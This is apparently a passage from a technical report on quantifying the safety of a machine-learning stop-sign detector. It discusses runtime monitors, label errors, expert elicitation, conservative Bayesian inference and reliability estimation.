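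A more serious concern is that the calculation above assumes the monitor catches 30% of the misses that wrong labels hide, although the developers measured that share only on visible misses. A sign that people overlooked may well get past the monitor too. On a poster about the same work, Kläs and colleagues keep the label term separate, so the 30% reduction does not apply to hidden misses. The last row of the table then changes from 0.0015 to about 0.0011, and the detector is allowed to miss only 70 signs instead of 105. The poster's version is the safer choice unless someone has tested the monitor on images that people find hard to label.

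The stated confidence level also needs adjusting. If two bounds each hold with 0.9999 confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 0.9998, and with all five inputs it falls to 0.9995. Developers can restore it to 0.9999 by calculating each bound at 0.99998. For the miss rate, this lowers the uncorrected limit only from 149 misses to 144.

A good detector makes its monitor hard to assess, because it leaves few misses to test the monitor on. If the detector misses only 40 signs and the monitor catches 17 of them, the share caught is again 42.5%, but its lower bound falls from 0.30 to 0.17. If the monitor catches four of ten misses, the lower bound is below 0.03.

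The example has this problem. The monitor's figure comes from a detector with about 200 misses, but no row of the table allows more than 192. If the developers used the same 100,000 images for both measurements, the detector would fail the test, even though the monitor was meant to help it pass.

The developers would do better to test the detector and the monitor as one unit and count only the 115 misses without a warning. Ignoring label errors, the limit for such misses is 127 if the car checks its position, so the pair passes. The separate calculation is stricter because it combines two pessimistic estimates, a high miss rate and a low detection rate, which are unlikely to be true at once. With a label error rate of 0.001, however, the limit falls to 44. The developers would then need better labels or a monitor that catches at least 156 of the 200 misses.

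### Uncertainty wrappers

A monitor has to identify doubtful answers. The detector's average miss rate can't be used for this because it is the same for a clean sign at noon and a muddy one at dusk. The Fraunhofer group's uncertainty wrapper, a separate program around a finished model, estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong. It works with any model because it doesn't use the model's inner workings.

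The estimate has two parts, input quality and scope compliance. For input quality, engineers first list factors that make errors more likely, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree then divides the target application scope into areas with similar uncertainty, as described in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023). Each leaf, or end point, of the tree holds the uncertainty for its area. For scope compliance, the wrapper checks other factors to estimate the probability that the model is working outside its scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) gives the car's satellite position as an example of such a factor. It calls an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound on the probability of error at a stated confidence level.

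The numbers in this example for the stop-sign detector are invented. One leaf of the tree covers daylight with a clear view. The detector missed 10 of 50,000 signs there, so the upper bound at a confidence level of 0.9999 is 0.06%. Another leaf covers heavy rain at dusk, where the detector missed 12 of 2,000 signs and the upper bound is 1.5%. If the component warns whenever the estimate exceeds 1%, it warns in heavy rain at dusk but not in clear daylight. Near the French border, the scope check might estimate a 2% probability of being abroad. The combined estimate in clear daylight would then be 1 − (1 − 0.0006)(1 − 0.02), or about 2.1%, so the component would warn in clear daylight too.

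The bound for rain at dusk is two and a half times the observed rate because the leaf contains few images. A finer tree describes each situation more closely but leaves less data in each leaf, which loosens the bounds. Each bound also applies only to the average over its leaf. If nobody listed stickers on signs as a factor, a sign covered in stickers gets the same low estimate as a clean one in the same light. The leaves' hard boundaries, which the title of the 2022 study refers to, are another weakness because a slightly heavier shower can move an image into a different leaf and make the estimate jump.

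Most published wrappers are for camera images in cars. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* applies the method to numerical data and to models with much lower error rates. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends it to models that combine several measurements from the same source, such as many successive images of a sign taken from a car.

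### How many failures monitors catch

The 30% in the example is an assumption, but researchers have measured several monitors, including one that fits the example closely. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, noticed that when a network misses a traffic sign, some of its internal signals often still respond at the sign's location. They trained a second network to examine these locations and raise an alarm for missed signs. When they set it to find 80% of the misses, about 90% of its alarms were correct on Belgian and German images in normal conditions, but only 76.5% were correct on the Belgian images in simulated fog. The 80% seems to refer only to misses where the internal signals responded, so the share of all misses found may be lower. The sign detector was also much worse than the one in the example, missing 25% of the signs on the Belgian images in normal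 conditions and 60% in fog.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor for a person detector. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose image model and treats a mismatch as a sign that the detector may be failing. They trained the monitor on images with known misses and set it to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in everyday photographs. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%, so the share of people missed fell by 56.6%. In rain, snow and fog, the reduction was only 15.6%.

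These percentages describe only the accepted images, so developers can't use them directly as d, the share of all misses that the monitor catches. On the everyday photographs, d must be at least 56.6%, because the monitor also removes some people from the count by rejecting their images. The poor result in bad weather is more worrying, because warnings matter most then. A single value for d is valid only if the misses in the monitor's test come from the same mix of conditions as the misses on the road.

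Zimmermann and colleagues also tried three general methods that look for images unlike the training data. In the everyday photographs these methods accepted, the detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people, hardly more than without a monitor. Unfamiliarity alone is a weak predictor of misses because the detector often works well on unfamiliar images and can miss people in familiar ones.

### The price of false alarms

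The 2022 formula contains no term for false alarms. If the monitor warned about everything, d and g would both be 1 and the failure probability would be zero. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a neural network whose monitor warns about every input is safe but performs badly. A monitor for the stop-sign detector would also have to process all the images without a stop sign. At ten images a second, wrong warnings on 1% of images would mean one false alarm every ten seconds on average. A driver would soon ignore the warnings, and a car that slowed down for each one would be a nuisance and perhaps a danger.

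Developers therefore have to limit false alarms with a separate requirement, which is difficult with current monitors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A scope monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits of a normal approach. A distribution monitor checks whether simple properties of the image, such as brightness, are within the range of the training data. A model monitor checks the network's internal signals for signs of an error.

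| Monitors in use | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of all images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 23% | 15.9% |
| Distribution | 20% | 15.0% |
| Model | 20% | 6.6% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% |

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The monitors complement each other well, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. But the combination also rejects 39% of the images that the network got right, and Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use. The 42.5% of errors that the monitor catches in the stop-sign example is therefore plausible, but such a monitor could also reject many correct results, which the safety calculation doesn't show.

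### When a better model weakens its monitor

A value of d measured with one version of the model may not hold for the next. The formula multiplies m by 1 − d, so halving the miss rate halves the number of failures without a warning only if the monitor catches the same share of the new model's misses.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this assumption in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor without machine learning detected obstacles with lidar and could brake in an emergency. They ran five versions of the network, taken from successive stages of training, through the same 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the trips with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds before each crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause any.

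In normal traffic, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the monitor prevented 76% of these crashes. The fifth version crashed 0.29 times per kilometre without the monitor, but the monitor prevented 57% of these crashes, because training had mostly removed the kinds that it could handle. With the monitor, the fifth version crashed slightly more often than the second, 0.125 against 0.120 times per kilometre. Averaged over all levels of traffic, the rates with the monitor were 0.174 for the fifth version and 0.154 for the second. Assuming that the monitor still worked as well as before would have given an average of 0.107 for the fifth version, 39% below the true rate.

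Terrosi and colleagues wanted to show that the effect can occur, which is enough to rule out an argument that simply assumes a constant d. These cars drove terribly, and the researchers do not claim that a mature product would show the same numbers, or even the same trend. Developers have to assess the model and the monitor together after every change to the model, which is another reason to directly count the misses that occur without a warning.

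### Why general out-of-scope detectors get no credit

The calculation includes the check on the car's position but not a general detector that flags unusual images. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors only as a last line of defence and leaving their effect out of the formula, because developers have to train them on one class of examples only. Developers can measure a detector's false alarm rate on a representative sample of images from inside the scope, but they can't collect such a sample of everything outside it, so they can't determine what share of that the detector would catch. Benchmarks can show that one detector does better than another on a given set of strange images, but they don't provide an absolute detection rate.

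The runway experiment supports this. Dario and colleagues altered their test images in several ways and measured how many of the network's errors the distribution monitor caught. It caught 16% of them with moderate frosted blur and all of them with moderate defocus blur, but only because it rejected every defocused image. A developer could use either figure for g. The right value depends on which disturbances will occur outside the scope and how often, and developers who knew that could have included those disturbances in the scope.

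The position check is different because developers can count how often cars go abroad and how often the satellite receiver is wrong. But the value of 0.495 assumes that half of all out-of-scope cases occur abroad. If the true share is a tenth, g falls to about 0.1 and the permitted miss rate drops from 0.0025 to 0.0022. The 99% affects the result much less than the 50%.

Such a check also requires a scope with measurable limits. "Public streets in Germany" has them, at least for the country. But people can apply even a precise definition loosely. In the runway experiment, only 64% of the training images lay within the limits of a normal approach. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), domain experts traditionally write such definitions by hand early in development. The paper proposes deriving them from data instead, in a bounded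 and deterministic form that a monitor can check. This would show whether a situation lies inside the recorded limits, but it would not help with a change that none of the recorded quantities reflects, such as a new stop sign design.

### How many labels are wrong

The label error rate of 0.001 in the example looks optimistic. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used image collections. Several people in turn marked every object they could find, and at least eleven people then judged what each object was. Experts also searched a sample of images from each collection for objects missing from the labels.

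| Collection | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels | Larger, clearly recognisable objects missing, relative to the number of original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |

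The figure for KITTI is high partly because the experts also counted objects in regions that the original labellers had deliberately left out. The last column is fairer to all four collections because it includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose identity was clear to most of the people who judged them. Even the lowest figure in that column is 2.4%, almost ten times the highest miss rate in the table. If it were used as e in the formula, no detector could pass.

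A stop sign at an intersection is easier to find than a distant pedestrian, and a company testing a safety component should take more care than the creators of a research benchmark. In the strict comparison, only 0.1% to 1.2% of the original labels gave an object the wrong name, and the lower figure matches the assumption in the example. For a component that must not overlook objects, however, a missing label is more dangerous than a wrong one.

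Showing that the labels are good enough requires a separate test. To confirm an error rate of at most 0.001 at a confidence level of 0.9999, someone would have to check the labels of 9,206 randomly chosen stop signs and find no errors. The checkers would also have to be more reliable than the labels, which is hard when even the new labels for Cityscapes miss 3.8% of the visible objects.

Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate from the agreement between several labellers. This works poorly if the labellers make the same mistakes, such as overlooking a sign in deep shadow. Penquitt and colleagues found that people who are unsure tend to accept a suggested label, although the effect varied between datasets and was weak or absent in KITTI. Software that searches for label errors offers only limited help so far, because methods that had done well on artificial errors struggled with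 real ones.

For stop signs, developers can avoid part of the problem by using a survey of intersections known to have them. They can then include in the test set every image taken from a car approaching one of these signs, whether or not anyone can see the sign in the image. This wouldn't work for pedestrians, because they move around.

### Trusting an estimate of use outside the scope

Without out-of-scope detection, each increase of 0.0001 in the probability s uses up a twentieth of the accepted bound. When s reaches 0.002, nothing is left, and even a detector that never misses a sign in Germany could not meet the bound.

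Kläs and colleagues estimate the probability of use outside the scope from records of where the fleet has driven, images from those trips and how often signs changed in the past, and they let it increase over time. They also say that such a probability usually can't be estimated from statistics alone, and that the experts who supply the rest should be pessimistic enough to match the confidence level.

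It is hard for experts to give a reliable estimate at a confidence level of 0.9999. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert knowledge into probabilities, reports a case in which only 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. It also describes anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting number. An engineer who has already heard that 0.0005 would be convenient is therefore a poor source for an independent estimate.

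The usual remedy is to test the experts first on questions from their own field to which the organisers know the answers, and to give more weight to those who do well. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews 33 applications of one such method, the Classical Model. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, but the performance-weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses a larger collection, with 530 experts and 580 test questions, and also finds that weighting by performance improved the estimates. Taking the median of the experts' combined probability distributions also gave better estimates than combining their individual medians.

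Averaging experts' single-number estimates can be risky. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' point forecasts vary widely and that their errors seem to follow a distribution with very fat tails, in which huge errors are not rare. In simulations with such distributions, averages may not converge as the sample grows. If three experts put s at 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.01, the average is about 0.0035, which exceeds the accepted bound. The median is 0.0005, which leaves three quarters of the bound for the detector. Neither the average nor the median shows whether the third expert is confused or has thought of something the other two missed.

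It therefore makes sense to rely on judgement as little as possible. Developers can count trips abroad in the fleet's records, which are better evidence than any expert's estimate, but a count needs a margin as well. If 25 of 100,000 randomly chosen encounters with stop signs took place abroad, the upper bound on the proportion abroad is about 0.0005 at a confidence level of 0.9999, which is the example's entire allowance for use outside the scope.

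Suppose there is a one in 2,000 chance that the authorities replace every stop sign with a new design before the developers next review the detector. This gives the same s of 0.0005 as a fleet that meets one in 2,000 of its stop signs in France, but the risk is different. The failures in France are spread over many cars and days, and a position check prevents most of them. If the authorities replace the signs, every car in the fleet may start missing them at once, and the position check won't catch this because the cars are still in Germany.

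## Evidence from development, and how Bayesian methods combine it with test results

Suppose two suppliers each offer a stop-sign detector, and both detectors process 4,000 independent test images without a miss. The first supplier spent two years collecting images, had every label checked twice and investigated each error it found. The second finished in a month. A classical test needs 4,601 images without a failure to confirm, at a confidence level of 0.9999, that the probability of failure per image is within the accepted bound of 0.002, so neither detector passes.

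Under the two-branch structure, the first supplier's care counts towards ALARP but not as evidence that the detector meets its bound. Bayesian assessors do count it as evidence for the bound. They express their beliefs about the failure probability before the test as a prior distribution, then update it with the test results. An assessor who starts out confident enough in the first detector could accept it after 4,000 images and still reject the second.

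### Should careful development count?

Kläs and colleagues leave construction and analysis out of the quantitative claim because these phases remove faults without showing how often the remaining faults will cause failures. A team that has corrected 200 errors still does not know how many signs the detector will miss. Similarly, nobody knows how to convert a week of hyperparameter search into a reduction in the failure probability. Leaving such evidence out also keeps a supplier from swaying the assessor by describing its own diligence well.

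*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers automated cars, for which the events that matter are so rare that road testing alone may never show whether the cars are safe enough. Assessors of conventional systems already rely on evidence of sound design and a good development process, and Zhao and colleagues want a rigorous way to combine such evidence with test results.

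A more basic argument for Bayesian methods is that whoever approves the detector wants to know how probable it is that this particular detector meets its bound, and a classical confidence level is not that probability. An assessor who refuses to state a prior but treats the confidence level as that probability has in effect used a prior without examining it.

However, a full prior is hard to justify. It has to assign a probability to every range of possible failure probabilities, and experience with earlier projects can't support that much detail. Assessors therefore tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. This may do little harm when the data contain many failures, but safety tests produce few or none, so the conclusion depends heavily on details that the assessor made up. Before any testing, even a uniform prior, which looks neutral, gives the detector a 99.8% chance of violating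 its bound.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires much less from the assessor. In its simplest form, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, an engineering target well below the accepted bound p₀. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

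For a test without failures, that prior is easy to find. The share θ has to lie somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean test result supports a detector at ε least, because within this range such a detector is the most likely to fail the test, so the whole share goes there. The remaining 1 − θ does the most damage just above p₀, where a detector violates the bound but has the best chance of getting through the test anyway. After n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the detector meets the bound is therefore at least

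θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, an engineering target of 10⁻⁶ and the bound of 0.002, we can imagine 10,000 detectors, of which 9,000 have a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 have one just above 0.002. After 3,505 tests each, about 8,969 of the good detectors and an average of 0.9 of the bad ones have had no failure. A detector that has passed every test is therefore good with a probability of 0.9999. The classical test needs 4,601 images for the same confidence, so the prior belief reduces the number needed by about 1,100.

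The same formula gives the numbers for other prior beliefs:

| Prior confidence θ in the target of 10⁻⁶ | Failure-free tests for a confidence of 0.95 | Failure-free tests for a confidence of 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,570 | 5,701 |
| 0.5 | 1,472 | 4,603 |
| 0.9 | 374 | 3,505 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 2,307 |
| Classical test, no prior | 1,497 | 4,601 |

Raising the prior confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the number of tests needed by about 1,100 in both columns. That is a reduction of three quarters for a target confidence of 0.95, and less than a quarter for 0.9999. The zero in the table is correct but a little alarming. It means that an assessor who is already 99% sure needs no tests to be 95% sure.

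Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for automated cars. With a prior confidence of 0.9 that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles. With a prior confidence of 0.1, the Bayesian method requires 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes up the method because high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount.

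Even with these savings, the most demanding targets require too much testing to be practical. For aircraft software that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours, a prior confidence of 0.9 that it meets a much stricter target would cut the required testing from three billion hours to about 750 million, or 85,000 years.

The engineering target matters as much as θ. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the detector misses at most one sign in a thousand, which is half the accepted bound, the required number of tests doubles to about 7,000, more than the classical test requires. No amount of failure-free testing supports a bound below the engineering target, because the assessor's stated confidence doesn't rule out a miss rate exactly equal to the target.

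### Two meanings of confidence

The figures 3,505 and 4,601 both have a confidence of 0.9999, but the classical confidence describes the test procedure, while the Bayesian confidence is the probability that a detector that passed the test meets the bound, given the assessor's prior beliefs.

The difference matters when the prior is wrong. A detector with a failure probability of exactly 0.002 has a 0.09% chance of getting through 3,505 images without a miss, nine times the 0.01% that the classical test allows. If a careless supplier persuades the assessor to accept θ = 0.9, the public is exposed to that higher risk. The classical test has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how likely a detector was to be good before testing. Suppose only one detector in ten submitted to an assessor is good, and the rest are slightly worse than the bound. Of those that get through 4,601 images, about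 0.09% violate the bound, not the 0.01% that a reader might infer from the confidence level.

A regulator writing one rule for all suppliers therefore has good reason to prefer the classical test, which does not depend on judging each supplier's claims. An assessor who knows one project well and has to decide about one detector gets a more useful answer from the Bayesian calculation.

A prior that is the worst case for one claim may be lenient for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case prior for a different claim, that the software will get through a given number of future demands without failing. Applied to the detector after 3,505 clean tests, their solution gives a probability of at least 94.3% that it will miss none of the next 10,000 signs. Reusing the earlier prior,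 with its bad detectors just above 0.002, would give 99.0% and underestimate the risk of a miss by a factor of more than five. In the worst-case prior for this claim, the bad detectors miss about one sign in 7,000. They are good enough to pass the test and easily meet the bound, but they are likely to miss at least one of the next 10,000 signs.

### What could justify the prior confidence

Zhao and colleagues would base θ on the proportion of earlier systems, built and verified in the same way, that turned out to be as good as intended after long use. The assessor then lowers the figure somewhat because the records may be unreliable, and can raise it if the system runs in simulation without failing. Their main example is a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car when the learned driving software goes wrong. If that subsystem avoids machine learning, engineers can verify it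 by conventional means, and the record of earlier systems like it may well support a high θ.

A learned detector has no such record yet. If every earlier detector from the same team met the engineering target, an assessor would need 29 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such detectors do. Establishing with the same confidence that just one of them met a target of 10⁻⁶ would require observing it at about three million stop signs without a miss. A large fleet could encounter that many signs, but few teams have 29 comparable detectors, and methods change so fast that the early ones may no longer be comparable.

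The target of 10⁻⁶ is hard to believe for a camera component. With a more modest engineering target of 0.0005, a quarter of the accepted bound, θ = 0.9 requires 4,670 tests, slightly more than the classical number. A detector that just meets this target would have less than a 10% chance of passing that many tests without a miss. For such a component, the example's saving of 1,100 images depends on a belief that hardly anyone could currently defend.

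If records are missing, assessors have to rely on expert judgement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) includes independent test results, robustness analyses, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems in the evidence given to the experts. Salako and Muhammad accept that such evidence may not point to one correct value of the prior confidence. If several values are defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each. In the table above, lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 1,098 tests, so an assessor who can't choose between the two can run the longer test. That is probably the best way to use the method for a bound as high as 0.002, where testing another thousand images takes little effort compared with arguing about θ.

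A team may also want to carry over evidence from an earlier version of the detector. For this case, Zhao and colleagues add a second belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, far more than the old version needed from scratch.

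In this last case the assessor has to test for longer despite having more evidence than before, because the argument has no separate prior for the new version. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineering target, but claims only that the new one is probably no worse. If the assessor can justify the original belief for the retrained model too, it is better to state that belief and test the new version on its own.

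### The cost of a single failure

The calculation so far assumes that the detector makes no mistakes in its test, which is a demanding assumption for a learned component. After one failure, the method uses the prior under which a good detector is least likely to have produced that failure. If the prior can give good detectors a failure probability of zero, then under that prior a single miss proves that this detector isn't good. The conservative confidence drops to zero, and no further testing can restore it.

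The assessor can prevent this by stating a lower limit on the failure probability that any such component can achieve. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ for the stop-sign detector. With one miss, the detector then needs about 8,450 tests in total for a confidence of 0.9999, compared with 3,505 without a miss and about 5,870 in the classical test with one miss. With a limit of 10⁻⁹, it needs about 10,750. Assuming that no detector is perfect therefore works in the detector's favour, although it sounds pessimistic, and the assessor has to defend the assumption like any other claim. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which errors persisted throughout. This makes a limit above zero credible but does not establish its value.

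Conservative Bayesian inference requires a very large number of miles when there have been many failures. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a fleet has had 43 fatal accidents and the company wants to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. The miles needed are 5.0 billion under the classical calculation, 6.4 billion under Bayesian inference with a uniform prior, and 79 billion under conservative Bayesian inference, even with a prior confidence of 0.9. The prior belief that the cars are very safe no longer helps, because it is hard to reconcile with 43 fatal accidents.

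### When nobody recorded the type of failure

A binary classifier can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing something, and many operating records don't distinguish between the two. In an August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad asked whether conservative Bayesian inference is still conservative when applied to such records. Their example is a monitor in an automated car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. An assessor wants to show that the sum of the monitor's two error probabilities is at most some bound.

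They prove four theorems, one for each combination of two conditions. The assessor either knows the types of the failures or doesn't. And the assessor can justify a lower limit either for the total error probability only, or for each type separately. The least confidence has the same form in all four cases:

aL₂ / [aL₂ + (1 − a)L₁].

Here a is the prior confidence that the monitor meets its engineering target. L₂ is the lowest probability that a monitor meeting the target would produce the observed record, and L₁ is the highest probability that a monitor violating the bound would produce it. The theorems differ only in where these extremes occur.

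The first scenario contains no failures. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor errs in at most 1.09×10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and wants to be 95% confident in some higher bound. All four theorems then require the same number of decisions, so not knowing the types of failure doesn't increase that number.

In the second scenario, confidence in the monitor has just reached 95% when the monitor makes one error, and the assessor has to work out how many further decisions without an error will restore that confidence. If the error comes after about 9×10¹¹ decisions, an assessor who knows its type and has a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type needs about 10¹³ more. An assessor who ignores the types would conclude that about 10¹⁰ are enough. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second without a break, would take about three years to make 10¹³ decisions and about a day to make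 10¹⁰. If the assessor knows the type but has a limit only for the total, confidence falls to zero and never recovers.

The gap arises because two error probabilities allow a wider range of worst cases than one. With a single probability, a good monitor can either almost never fail, which makes the observed error very surprising, or fail as often as the target allows, which makes the long clean record slightly surprising, but it cannot do both. With two, it can almost never raise false alarms and still miss things as often as the target allows. If the observed error is a false alarm, both the error and the clean record then count as evidence against such a monitor. Where the only lower limit is on the total error probability, the probability of a false alarm can even be zero, and one false alarm rules out every monitor for which it is zero.

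An assessor whose records don't show the type of each failure can avoid the mistake by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. Salako and Muhammad prove that this method is conservative, but it can leave the assessor with no confidence.

Their paper partly responds to Popov's 2026 critique. Popov compared the method, applied to a car as a black box, with an analysis that distinguished the car's modes of operation, and found that the black-box results were not always more cautious. Salako and Muhammad reply that they would have been if the method had taken the modes into account. That is true, but assessors often lack the information needed to do this, so much of Popov's criticism still holds in practice.

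It also raises the question of how finely to classify misses, which the paper leaves open. Missed stop signs could be divided into those under snow, those in low sun and those covered with stickers, each with its own tiny lower limit. Every division allows a worse worst case, so the more finely the assessor classifies a single miss, the more tests are needed to make up for it. For the detector's own bound, it is sensible to count only misses without a warning, as the target does. But the mathematics provides no rule for when to stop dividing, so someone still has to decide.

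### Doubts about the tests themselves

The calculations above also assume that the tests are independent, but an assessor can be only partly confident of this. The model in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) has a second unknown, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If this is higher than the overall failure probability, failures cluster. The assessor's prior includes how confident they are that the tests are correlated in this way.

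Even a small chance that test results are positively correlated limits the confidence that testing can provide. The worst case is now software that either fails every test or passes every test. If its overall failure probability is just above 0.002, it has about a 99.8% chance of passing, however long the test is. If the assessor of the stop-sign detector again has θ = 0.9 and gives a 1% chance to positive correlation, the conservative confidence cannot exceed 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01 × 0.998), or 98.9%. To reach 0.9999, the assessor would have to put the chance of correlation below one in 10,000.

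Beyond some point, more failure-free tests reduce confidence. A good detector with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is unlikely to get through ten million tests without a miss, so after such a run the all-or-nothing detector becomes the better explanation. Salako and Zhao mention that a run may be suspiciously good because the test cases are unusually easy or because the procedure that checks the answers overlooks failures. In some of their scenarios, an assessor is more confident after a few isolated failures than after none, because isolated failures show that the software doesn't fail in one unbroken run.

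The exception is software that might contain no faults. Salako and Zhao give the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system that is simple enough for an assessor to be 70% sure it has none. A fault-free system passes any number of tests, so more testing never lowers the assessor's confidence, although the doubt about correlation still limits how far that confidence can rise. This exception does not apply to software that relies on machine learning for a task as complex as driving.

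An all-or-nothing detector is implausible if the test images come from thousands of different intersections. An assessor who can defend that objection may add it to the prior knowledge, which removes the extreme case and improves the result. Still, the theorem rules out treating independence as a technical assumption that needs no evidence. At a confidence of 0.9999, the independence assumption needs about as much support as the rest of the argument combined.

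### Combining local robustness with the operational profile

One could turn an analysis directly into an estimate of the failure probability, rather than asking experts how much the analysis should count. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this with robustness, a model's ability to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. Robustness alone is weak evidence of safety, because a classifier that labels every input "dog" is perfectly robust. They therefore measure whether the model keeps giving the correct answer, and weight the result by how often such inputs occur.

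The method has four steps. The analyst first divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. In the image datasets that earlier researchers examined, pictures with different correct labels always differ by some minimum distance, so in a sufficiently small cell all inputs should have the same correct label. In the second step, the analyst estimates from a sample of real inputs how probable it is that the next input falls into each cell. The third step is to draw random inputs within a cell and count how often the model gets them wrong. Finally, the analyst multiplies the two figures for each cell and adds up the products:

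p = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability of meeting cell i in use and λᵢ is the share of inputs in it that the model gets wrong. This is the definition of the failure probability from the operational profile, with cells in place of single inputs.

For an artificial problem in which points in a square belong to one of two classes, Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells. The average error over all cells was 0.30%, and weighting by the operational profile raised it to 0.49%. The model made most of its errors near the border between the classes, where many of the points lay. A robustness score that ignored the profile would not have reflected this overlap.

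But the model's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, almost four times the estimate. On a second artificial dataset, with sparser training data, the error rate was 8.0% against an estimate of 0.83%. If the test points came from the same profile, as the method assumes its data do, the ordinary test is the fairer measure and the new estimate is too low, which is the dangerous direction. One possible cause is how the method treats cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the correct label for these cells, so the method uses the answer the model gives most often there. It therefore counts no errors in an empty cell where the model is consistently wrong.

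The paper's upper bounds also need checking. For the first dataset, the paper lists an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. With that variance, the paper's own formula gives a bound of about 0.0088. The listed bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Photographs have too many possible cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress the images to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile in this smaller space, and test the model only in a random sample of small regions around real images. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks, and to a real ground vehicle that reads five kinds of traffic sign. For the ground vehicle, they also trained a version of the detector to resist small disturbances.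 Its average precision on ordinary images fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimate showed that such training can make a model less reliable overall, which a robustness score alone would not have revealed.

The method rests on seven assumptions, including that the data represent the operational profile and that inputs are evenly distributed within a cell. The latter is doubtful for a camera on a car, because random changes to pixels look nothing like snow on a sign. The paper helpfully spells out its assumptions, so an assessor can challenge each one.

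Dong and colleagues present their estimate as a source of the prior knowledge that conservative Bayesian inference needs. Analysis would then supply θ, and an independent test would supply the remaining evidence. But their estimate of 0.5% on a toy problem is more than twice the stop-sign detector's accepted bound and thousands of times its engineering target of 10⁻⁶, so it could not support the θ of 0.9 in the example. The statistics of the tests that would follow also need work. According to Salako and Muhammad, Zhao and others argued in 2025 that scenario-based testing of automated vehicles still lacks a sound statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing, estimating the remaining risk and relying on simulators.

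## Field data: updating the argument after deployment

A test result applies to one version of a model, built into one system and used under one operational profile. All three can change once the component is in service. An operator who wants to keep relying on the safety argument therefore has to collect field data and decide how much the older evidence still counts.

### How test evidence expires

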